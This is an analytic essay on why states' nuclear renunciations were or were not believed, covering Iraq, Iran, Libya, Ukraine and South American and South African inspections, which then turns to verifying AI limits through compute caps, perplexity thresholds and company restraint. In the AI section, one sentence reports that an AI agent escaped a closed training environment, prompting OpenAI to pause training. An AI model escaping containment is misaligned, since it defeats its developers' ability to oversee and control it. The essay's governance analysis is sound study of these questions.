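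*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) puts more of the blame on the United States, which never persuaded Iraq that honesty would bring relief. The paper calls this problem the assurance dilemma. A state that threatens another must also convince it that the punishment will stop if it complies.

Events in 1995 support both Braut-Hegghammer and Pauly. In August Kamil fled to Jordan and began telling inspectors what he knew. Iraqi officials put boxes of hidden documents in a henhouse on his farm, so that they could blame him for hiding them, and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had genuinely been trying to disclose what it had hidden. At the time, the disclosure made Iraq look worse, because the new material revealed more work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected. Western analysts took this as proof that Iraq was good at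 hiding things.

UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq hid things, which meant asking to enter military sites and Saddam's palaces. The security service that concealed weapons documents also protected Saddam, so inspectors who learned its methods could learn how to reach him. Iraqi fears of spying had some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A former IAEA inspector also mentions in PNNL's oral history that UNSCOM was monitoring in Iraq "for other purposes".

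By then the United States was no longer offering Iraq relief from sanctions in return for disarming. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in October 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq had stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing. By then the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a nuclear bomb, but UNSCOM had many unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons.

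### Why didn't clean inspections persuade Washington?

Inspectors returned in November 2002, as American troops gathered nearby. Hans Blix, who now led UNSCOM's successor, described an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. The inspectors' main discovery was missiles that flew about 30 km further than the UN allowed. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

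American leaders had little faith in inspections. Vice President Dick Cheney said the Kamil affair showed that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did. Suppose an official thought there was a 90 per cent chance that Iraq was hiding weapons (the numbers are again invented, and inspectors again wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest states). How much a clean inspection changes the official's mind depends on how good the official thinks the inspectors are:

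| Share of cheats that inspectors catch | Chance of hidden weapons after one clean inspection | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 29% |
| 20% | 88% | 86% |

A government that initially saw a 30 per cent chance that Iraq had weapons would have lowered its estimate to 8 per cent after one of the more accurate inspections found nothing. The official who doubted both Iraq and the inspectors would hardly have changed their estimate. That official had some reason for doubt, since inspectors had missed a large programme before 1991. But someone who reasons this way can treat any result as evidence of guilt, because even a failure to find weapons suggests to them that Iraq hid them well.

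After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group had about 1,750 staff and had visited 1,200 suspect sites by October 2004, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). It found no stockpiles. In its key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. In its nuclear chapter, it judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design after 1991 and that the country's ability to build a bomb had steadily declined as its scientists lost their skills.

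The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Several senior Iraqis assumed he would restart the nuclear programme, and two scientists had kept enrichment documents and technology because they expected it to resume. The group's leader, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate that Saddam often gave guidance implicitly, so the lack of written orders proved little.

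Inspectors were therefore right that Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2003, but its rivals still had some reason to fear what it would do later. Long-term monitoring was the obvious way to address that fear. Iraq had accepted it in 1993 in the hope of having sanctions lifted, but the sanctions stayed in place.

### Would better evidence have prevented the war?

Why inspection failed to reassure the United States depends on why it invaded Iraq. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, perfect Iraqi weapons records would have removed an argument for the war but not the main reason for it. Two political scientists writing on the blog Duck of Minerva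 take the first view, arguing that the main aim was to stop a suspected Iraqi bomb.

President George W. Bush's own words suggest that by 2002 evidence was unlikely to sway him. In April of that year he said he had made up his mind that Saddam "needs to go". In March 2003 he said privately that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country. Pauly concludes that Saddam could have done nothing at that point to avoid an invasion.

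Better evidence would probably have mattered more in the early 1990s, when France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions in stages and Washington had not yet openly committed itself to removing Saddam. In May 1995 Aziz complained that gaps in Iraq's account made it hard for the two countries to argue on its behalf. Good records might also have weakened support for the 2003 war in Congress and among America's allies, since Congress's votes and the allies' troops depended partly on the claim that Iraq was armed.

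### Iran accepts a cap

Iran's case tests whether good records would have been enough. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete.

Inspectors gained more access in Iran than in any other state under ordinary safeguards. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA also monitored its uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed secret supplies of both uranium and centrifuges. The agreement also set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes if Iran refused access to a suspicious site.

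Most of the new measures in the 2015 agreement put temporary limits on Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons. Iran had already legally renounced the weapons when it joined the NPT in 1970, and it repeated that promise in the agreement. The cap on working centrifuges lasted ten years, and the caps on enrichment and the size of the uranium stockpile lasted fifteen. Inspectors could check these limits very well because they were set as weights, percentages and numbers of machines. Supporters valued the extra warning time, but critics, above all Israel's government, thought Iran would simply wait for the limits to expire.

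The IAEA regularly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy-water allowance twice in 2016 and then sent the surplus abroad. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Pauly's *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025) credits the previous administration with making the deal possible by separating the nuclear dispute from missiles and armed groups. The agreement therefore left out two issues that Trump later gave as reasons to withdraw.

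Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to break them. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

| | Under the 2015 agreement | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 200 kg | More than 9 tonnes |
| US estimate of the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb | About a year | Probably less than a week |
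| Inspectors' access | Additional Protocol and extra monitoring | Basic safeguards agreement |

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent usually used in weapons. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of those 7 would have to remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, 988 to reach 60 per cent and 992 to reach 90 per cent.

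### The attacks and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, partly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. American bombers joined the attack on 22 June.

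American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel's government argued that it could not wait until Iran started building one, and the growth of Iran's uranium stock had made that argument stronger than it was in 2018. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at the time of the attack. This contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

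The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also left inspectors unable to account for the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and UN sanctions returned in September. Another war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's report of 1 September still used the June 2025 figure because the agency could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) explains.

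In October Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, urged Iran at the Security Council to grant immediate access, which he has called Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By mid-November the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Grossi told the IAEA's board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

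Iran may be keeping inspectors out because it is hiding uranium for a bomb. It may also fear that whatever it tells them will help whoever bombs it next, and some Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel. Either motive would lead Iran to refuse inspections, so its refusal doesn't show which is stronger.

Iraq's history suggests that bombing can make a state's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam responded by putting more resources into a secret programme. Iraq avoided sensitive foreign help that might have alerted intelligence agencies.

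### Records, suspicion and elections

Iraq looked guilty before 1998 largely because it had destroyed its records, but missing records cannot explain why the United States left the agreement with Iran in 2018. Iran looked guilty because it had kept its records. Israeli agents had stolen an archive of its earlier weapons research, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the files as proof that Iran meant to use them again. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. South Africa had avoided both problems by showing its records to inspectors.

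Rivals held hostile beliefs about both Iraq and Iran, but those beliefs do not explain when the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement. The 2016 election is a better explanation, since the Obama and Trump administrations received similar IAEA reports about Iran and drew opposite conclusions about the agreement. Elections explain less about Iraq, because American policy had hardened under President Bill Clinton, before Bush took office.

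Iraq suspected inspectors of spying, so it had reason to restrict access even after it had no weapons to hide. Those restrictions made its rivals more suspicious. But no improvement in inspection would have been enough in Iraq after 1998 or Iran in 2018, because the opposing government wanted something that a clean report could not provide.

### What does a state get for giving up the bomb?

A state that renounces nuclear weapons also has to believe a promise, namely that others will not take advantage of it afterwards.

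Libya had bought centrifuges and a warhead design from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, though it struggled to use them. In October 2003 American and British agents intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and privately told the Libyan government. Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us* (2025) argues that this discretion helped reassure Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, who feared that a confession would become a pretext for war. Libya renounced its programme that December, and by September 2004 everything from Khan's network had left the country. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Britain promised in writing not to use force. In 2011 both countries joined a military intervention to protect civilians in Libya's civil war, and the intervention helped rebels overthrow and kill Qaddafi. Memoirs by American officials suggest that the 2003 bargain barely came up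 when they debated whether to intervene. A ruler deciding whether to disarm will still notice that Qaddafi disarmed and was later overthrown with help from the countries he had bargained with, even though supporters of the intervention can reasonably say that disarming did not entitle him to massacre his opponents.

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. People still dispute whether Ukraine had given up a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles immediately. But Ukraine had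 physical custody of the weapons, as well as factories that had built some of the missiles, and might have gained control of the weapons in a year or two. It would then have had to maintain the warheads without Russian help and probably under sanctions. If it never had control, Ukraine was closer to a latent nuclear power with an exceptionally large stock of fissile material than to a nuclear-armed state, but it still gave up a great deal in return for a promise.

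North Korea has drawn a lesson from Libya. In 2018 its state media said the United States had "coaxed" Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force". But one broken promise does not make later bargains impossible, since Iran signed its agreement four years after Qaddafi's death.

The timing of each side's concessions also matters, because some are harder to reverse than others. Iran could not quickly recover the uranium it had shipped out, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. Ukraine received reactor fuel in return for its warheads, and Russia could not take the fuel back when it broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Pauly suggests giving sanctions an expiry date, so that a government would have to act to renew them. This would make promises of sanctions relief easier to believe, but it would not protect a disarmed state from invasion. Since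 2022 Ukraine has therefore sought binding security guarantees from its allies instead of another memorandum.

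## Did inspection create trust, or follow it?

Inspectors found no nuclear programme in Iraq in 2003, and the United States went to war anyway. If a hostile government can ignore a clean report, friendly governments may also make up their minds without one. Perhaps other governments believed Sweden, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa because those states visibly no longer needed a bomb, and inspections then confirmed that judgement.

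An essay from the Hoover Institution explains renunciation mainly by states' interests. It argues that West Germany had to renounce nuclear weapons in 1954 to enter the Western alliance, and that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have been less secure with a bomb because their neighbours would have turned against them.

### The order of events

In all five states, interests changed before inspectors could check all the nuclear material:

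- Swedish officers seem to have believed by the 1960s that the United States would protect them. Sweden dropped its weapons plans in 1966, and the IAEA began full inspections in 1975.
- Japan had American protection from 1952. It accepted full inspection only after ratifying the NPT in 1976.
- Argentina and Brazil settled their river dispute in 1979, drew closer during the Falklands War of 1982 and both had civilian governments by 1985. ABACC's inspections began in 1992.
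- South Africa saw Cuba agree in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, as Soviet support there was also fading. By early 1990 de Klerk was starting to end apartheid. IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991.

This order is weaker evidence than it looks. Inspectors need a government's consent, and a government that still wants a bomb will usually refuse, so inspectors would tend to arrive after a change of interests even if their work convinced everyone. It is more useful to ask what the doubters thought after interests had changed but before inspectors had full access.

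In Sweden's case, the doubters were already fairly relaxed. American officials judged a Swedish bomb unlikely in 1960, fifteen years before full inspections began.

In South America, doubts remained after interests had changed. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* describes how a Brazilian former military minister told a newspaper in 1985 that Brazil would have its first bomb in 1990. The following year, Argentina proposed a regional inspectorate, partly to prevent this. The paper also cites a nuclear engineer who thought in the 1970s that even a simple agreement like the one on the Itaipu dam would be impossible if a neighbour had 20 kg of plutonium. If that was right, nuclear restraint helped the two countries settle their dispute, as well as resulting from the settlement.

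South Africa had lost its main reason for having a bomb by 1990, but African governments and the ANC still demanded a full account of its uranium, because the change of motive did not reveal where the uranium was.

West Germany is a helpful comparison because it joined NATO in 1955 but did not ratify the NPT until 1975. *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015), a preliminary conference paper, notes that many observers in Moscow and Washington remained very anxious about West German intentions until ratification, and then regarded the matter as settled. American protection alone had evidently not been enough to reassure them. But West Germany had also spent the early 1970s improving its relations with the Soviet bloc, which could explain the change in Moscow. The Hoover Institution essay calls the NPT pledge a precondition for those better relations. If so, the renunciation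 helped bring about the political change that might otherwise seem to explain why others believed it.

### Did inspection keep trust alive?

Interests may have to change first, but they can change back, so defenders of inspection can argue that it matters most later, when a new government or a crisis might revive old suspicions.

Some go further and credit contact between the two sides with creating trust. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *Nuclear Diplomacy Between Brazil and Argentina*, stresses that a joint working group met every 120 days, and that the presidents' visits to secret plants led to further agreements and eventually to ABACC. She recommended the example to North and South Korea a month after their leaders met in April 2018. The Korean summits did not lead to inspections, and Sukin and Mukherjee (2025), in *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, report that Kim Jong Un had officially rejected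 reunification. This is only one case, and North Korea already had nuclear weapons, but it suggests that dialogue builds trust mainly between governments that already have reasons to want it.

The best evidence that inspection preserves trust comes from South America. ABACC has kept working through Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, the dispute over Brazil's covered centrifuges, and several pairs of presidents who disliked each other. In 2023 Javier Milei, then running for president of Argentina, called Brazil's President Lula a corrupt communist, but their quarrel did not spread to nuclear matters. However, the two countries also trade heavily and have no territory to fight over, so they might have stayed on good terms without ABACC. There is no publicly known case in which one government grew suspicious and a clean inspection reassured it, which would be clearer evidence.

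South Korea is a different test, because its confidence in the United States has fallen while IAEA inspections have continued. In polls that Do Young Lee reports in Sukin and Mukherjee's collection, the share of South Koreans who thought the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them fell from 51.3 per cent in 2023 to 39.3 per cent in 2024. Around 70 per cent wanted their country to have its own bomb. Yet Fuhrmann judged in 2025 that South Korea had signalled restraint credibly. This suggests that trust in South Korea does not depend only on its alliance, since otherwise other governments should now suspect a secret programme.

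Inspectors are probably responsible for some of the trust in South Korea's restraint, since they help other governments distinguish between talking about a bomb and building one. That restraint is also easier to believe because South Korea has done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing.

Changed interests and inspection therefore seem to resolve different doubts. A new alliance or a peace settlement gives others a reason to think that a state no longer wants a bomb. Inspectors can show where the state's nuclear material is and whether it has started a new programme. The United States needed little help from inspectors to believe Sweden, but African governments could not have settled their doubts about South Africa's uranium without inspections.

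### Why do states stop?

Comparative research mostly explains why states give up nuclear weapons programmes, and seldom why others believe them. It is still useful to anyone who doubts a state's renunciation, because each explanation suggests something different to watch.

In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), which covers sixteen countries, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state builds a bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally will deal with, and is strong or protected enough to deter an attack on its programme. If they are right, anyone who doubts a state's renunciation should watch its enemies and allies. Levite gives the United States much of the credit for nuclear restraint, because it created a political climate that encouraged states to forgo the bomb.

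In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) argues that economic policy is the better guide to which governments will accept regional nuclear agreements. Governments that are opening their economies are more likely to accept them than inward-looking, nationalist or religiously radical ones. The evidence comes from the Korean peninsula, South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. A later book, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Nuclear Logics*, tested five theories on nine states over forty years. It found that theories based on security threats predict far more nuclear weapons programmes than there have been.

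Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* examines how international norms influenced Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Leaders might renounce the bomb because they are persuaded they don't want one. They might still want one but conform to win approval or avoid disapproval, or they might imitate a country they admire. A persuaded government should keep its promise even if the rewards disappear, while a conforming one might not. A doubter would struggle to tell these two apart, because both would sign the same treaty and admit the same inspectors.

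The political scientist Vipin Narang divides hedgers according to what holds them back. Technical hedgers develop the ability to make a bomb without currently wanting one. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan, prepare in case an ally abandons them. Hard hedgers, such as Sweden in the 1950s and early 1960s, move closer to a weapon but lack the agreement at home to finish it. A stronger American guarantee should therefore do more to keep Japan from building a bomb than to restrain a state whose own politicians are divided.

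These theories are hard to test against each other because several things often changed at once. South Africa's enemies were withdrawing while de Klerk was trying to end the country's economic isolation, so its disarmament fits both Debs and Monteiro's argument and Solingen's. Collor and Menem were opening their economies when they created ABACC, as Solingen would expect, but generals had signed the first Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agreement a decade earlier.

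### What do the statistics show?

*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) tested which foreign policies made weapons-seeking states cut back their programmes between 1945 and 2012. For each year, it recorded which of ten policies a state faced and whether the state expanded or reduced its enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year.

States cut back their nuclear weapons efforts after more than 12 per cent of years with a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement, compared with 5 per cent of years without one. For limited defence agreements, the figures were over 13 per cent and 6 per cent. Reductions were slightly less common after years with sanctions (6 per cent) than after years without them (9 per cent). Petrovics argues that lasting cooperation works because it makes a state feel safer, while coercion can confirm its fears.

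Some of these comparisons rest on very few observations. States expanded their programmes after six of the 26 years in which they faced explicit military threats (23 per cent), compared with 14 per cent of other years. At the 14 per cent rate, there would have been about four expansions instead of six. Cooperation agreements may also be a result of restraint rather than a cause of it, since suppliers prefer to sign them with governments that already seem to be losing interest in a bomb.

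*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta 2020) is more favourable to pressure. Using data on all states that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity, it concludes that rewards work best when the United States combines them with punishment or the threat of it, and that leadership changes affect the chances of success. A reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* objected that the analysis treats all sanctions alike, whether they target a few individuals or cut off a whole industry.

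Mattiacci and Jones estimated separately how likely states were to start a nuclear weapons programme, finish it or abandon it. States with latent capability were more likely to start one, but also more likely to give one up, because they could restart it easily. The states most willing to stop are therefore often the ones that could most easily begin again, which makes their renunciation harder to trust. Mattiacci and Jones also found that the non-proliferation regime discouraged states from starting programmes but made those that already had one less likely to abandon it. This may be because the regime stops hesitant states early, so that those still running programmes are unusually determined.

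### Does latency provoke attack?

States that believe a latent power's promise should have less reason to threaten it, so studies of conflict can provide indirect evidence of trust. These studies disagree about whether latency itself makes a state safer. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states were less often the targets of military disputes. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found that latency invited coercion without deterring anyone.

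*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) examines what happened after states first acquired a latent nuclear capability, including deadly disputes, international crises and deployments of American troops. The results were mixed, which Fuhrmann attributes to whether a latent state shows restraint.

The conference paper that discusses West Germany comes closer to testing the effect of promises themselves. Fuhrmann paired latent states with their neighbours and the major powers for the years 1945 to 2000. States that had ratified the NPT were targeted in about 40 per cent fewer military disputes, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for factors such as trade, military power and past conflict. Latent states led by former rebels were about three times as likely to be targets as other latent states, and this link remained significant.

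These results favour the view that NPT members were trusted mainly for other reasons, such as having better relations with their neighbours, but ratification could have had an effect too small for the analysis to detect. Military disputes are also a crude measure of whether countries believed each other's renunciations, because two countries can clash over a border while agreeing that neither is building a bomb.

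### Who chooses to be inspected?

States that choose inspection are often those with the least to hide. Suppose 100 states are able to build a bomb, and 80 have lost interest in one while 20 still want one (the numbers are invented). If 72 of the uninterested states and 4 of the others accept inspectors, then 5 per cent of inspected states still want a bomb, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that inspection is very effective, even if it had changed no government's plans.

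A rival wants to know which states to trust and does not care whether inspection made them trustworthy. If trustworthy states are more willing to admit inspectors, the rival could learn a great deal from a state's decision to do so, before the inspectors had measured anything. But if every state had to accept inspection, acceptance would reveal nothing, and the rival would depend entirely on what the inspectors found.

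States seldom choose inspection completely freely. The Arms Control Association's review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* notes how the United States worked to bring Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the NPT. Iraq had inspection imposed on it after losing a war. Such cases could help separate the effect of inspection from the effect of choosing it, but they are few and differ in many other ways.

The number of renunciations is also small. A Carnegie Endowment list names 22 states that abandoned weapons or weapons programmes. That falls to 18 without Japan, which studied the option but did not try to build a bomb, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons. Researchers who combine cases from different decades also assume that the same causes operated throughout. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, questions this assumption because nuclear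 technology has become easier to obtain and the NPT did not exist for the first part of the period.

### Which measures changed a doubter's mind?

The table below compares the main measures in the five countries. "Evidence" means a doubter's records, words or conduct show that the measure made it more confident. "Partial" means the doubter cited or relied on the measure but did not clearly change its mind about the state's promise. "Inferred" means the measure probably helped, but there is no direct evidence. "Not enough" means the doubters named in brackets still objected or asked for more.

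| Measure | Sweden | Japan | Argentina and Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Inferred | Not enough (China) | Inferred | Not enough (ANC) |
| Joining a treaty | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Not enough (African states) |
| An ally's protection | Inferred | Partial (US, Australia) | – | – |
| Dependence on suppliers | Partial (US) | Inferred | Inferred | – |
| Mutual inspection | – | – | Partial (IAEA, exporters) | – |
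| Dismantling or removing material and equipment | Inferred | Not enough (China) | Inferred | Evidence (IAEA) |
| Accounting for the past | Inferred | Inferred | – | Evidence (IAEA) |

Inspection itself increased confidence in South Africa, the clearest case of the IAEA changing its mind. The country's uranium accounts troubled the agency in 1992 but satisfied it a year later, once inspectors had checked the logbooks. South Africa's basic interests were much the same in both years. De Klerk had admitted to the bombs in the meantime, but his admission alone could not resolve the agency's doubts about the accounts.

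The evidence about ABACC is more limited. IAEA inspectors and nuclear exporters came to accept its work, but their acceptance does not show what Argentine or Brazilian officers believed about each other.

The IAEA may dominate the "Evidence" entries partly because it reports its conclusions, while rival governments usually keep theirs secret. Levite (2019) warns that research on nuclear reversal depends on good primary records, which are scarce. Brazilian and Argentine intelligence assessments from after 1992 would be among the most valuable records for this question. If officers in either country cited ABACC's findings when lowering their estimate of the other's nuclear threat, that would be direct evidence that inspection reassured a rival.

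## What could a state renounce in AI, and how does that differ from a bomb?

Sweden, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all renounced the same thing, a nuclear explosive, and inspectors knew which materials it required. Governments have not agreed on what the equivalent would be in AI. A state could make at least three different promises:

- It will not train AI systems above some agreed limit.
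- It will not build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every kind of work.
- It may build superior AI, but it will not use it to threaten other states.

Each promise needs different evidence. To believe the first, a rival has to know which of the country's computers are training models and how large the training runs are. This limit would be numerical, like the caps in Iran's 2015 agreement.

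The second promise concerns a result that nobody can yet define precisely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a general definition like the one above but acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on one. Nobody could build a nuclear bomb by accident, but a government could break this promise without meaning to, because developers can't predict exactly what a more advanced model will be able to do.

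The third promise is about how a state will behave once it is stronger than everyone else. Inspectors could count every chip in the country and still not know whether the state would keep this promise. Ukraine relied on such a promise in 1994, when Russia pledged to respect its borders.

### AI latency

A latent AI power would be a state that has kept its promise but could break it fairly soon. It would need five things:

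| What the state needs | Closest nuclear equivalent | Could the state give it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of advanced chips | Enrichment plants | Yes, but at great cost to its economy |
| Electric power | The electricity that runs those plants | Hardly, because homes and factories need it too |
| Skilled staff | Weapons engineers | No, though they can change jobs |
| Algorithms, the methods for training a model | Weapon designs | No, once enough people know them |
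| Existing models that it can train further | Partly enriched uranium | Only if it can find every copy |

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that several treat the supply of chips much as the nuclear regime treats fissile material. But a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because training does not use it up and its owner can later put it to other work.

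Both of Vaynman and Volpe's properties make agreements to limit AI difficult. Distinguishability is low, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or an army exploit them. Integration is high, since businesses and armed forces use the same chips and often the same models. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell what a data centre was doing might also see trade secrets, private data and military work. Together, low distinguishability and high integration put AI in or near the "dead zone" where agreements fail.

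A limit on the size of training runs would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to establish what a run was for. The ban on all nuclear explosives that Argentina and Brazil agreed to in 1991 had the same advantage, since it applied whatever the explosive was for.

Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb. Nuclear analysts start from a known requirement, such as 25 kg of uranium-235, but nobody knows the equivalent for superintelligence. Under a numerical limit, a state that already trains models just below it might need only one more training run to cross it, without constructing a new building that satellites could photograph. Better training methods could also shorten breakout time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a possible burst of such methods as early as 2027, partly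 discovered by AI.

Models are also easy to copy. Removing uranium from a plant leaves less of it there, which is why inspectors could draw up a balance in South Africa. A trained model is a computer file, so someone can copy it without leaving a shortfall in the accounts. Bacterial weapons pose a similar problem, because a state can regrow them from one small sample.

A state can destroy its chips, but some of its ability to make advanced AI would survive in what its researchers know. Deleting every copy of a model would meet the standard that inspectors applied to South Africa's bomb parts, since restoring the model would be no quicker than making a new one. But making a new one becomes easier as methods improve, so the state gives up less by deleting the model than it once spent on training it.

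### Companies and their governments

The five nuclear states owned or directed most of their sensitive nuclear work. In the United States, private companies train the most capable AI models, so if the government promised to respect a limit, it would have to make those companies obey it.

Companies have begun to restrain themselves. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Companies lose money and market position through such delays, so the delays are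 some evidence that the companies are cautious, but a foreign rival can learn much less from them about the American government.

Patell and Guest point out that the government can buy AI that it does not build itself. It has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also think AI companies have closer ties to the state than they do. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

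Military contracts also make inspection riskier, because the companies lose some of the advantage that Coe and Vaynman see in civilian plants.

### A limit on computation

A state could cap the computation used to train a model. Inspectors could estimate this computation before the model was finished, from the number of chips and how long they run.

A fixed cap becomes looser over time. Better software lets developers train a model of the same ability with less computation, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Suppose that a dangerous model would need *C* operations today, that the cap is *L*, and that better methods halve the requirement every *h* years. The dangerous model then fits under the cap after

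*t* = *h* log₂(*C*/*L*)

years. If the model needs eight times the permitted computation and the requirement halves every year (both numbers are invented), the cap protects other states for three years. A government could keep the original margin by halving the cap each year, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller training runs, which a state could hide in more places.

The price of running a finished model can fall because chips get cheaper, even if training the model takes as much computation as before. Cheaper running also weakens a cap on training computation, because a state could run many more copies of a permitted model, or let each copy work longer on a problem, and get more out of it without a new training run.

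### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a limit based on a property of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next, then over *N* fragments

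log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where *p*ₙ is the probability for the last fragment. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower scores are better. Developers also call the log-perplexity "loss".

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms of perplexity, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. OpenAI expects further large changes in what models can do when the figure reaches around 0.68 to 0.70.

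A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

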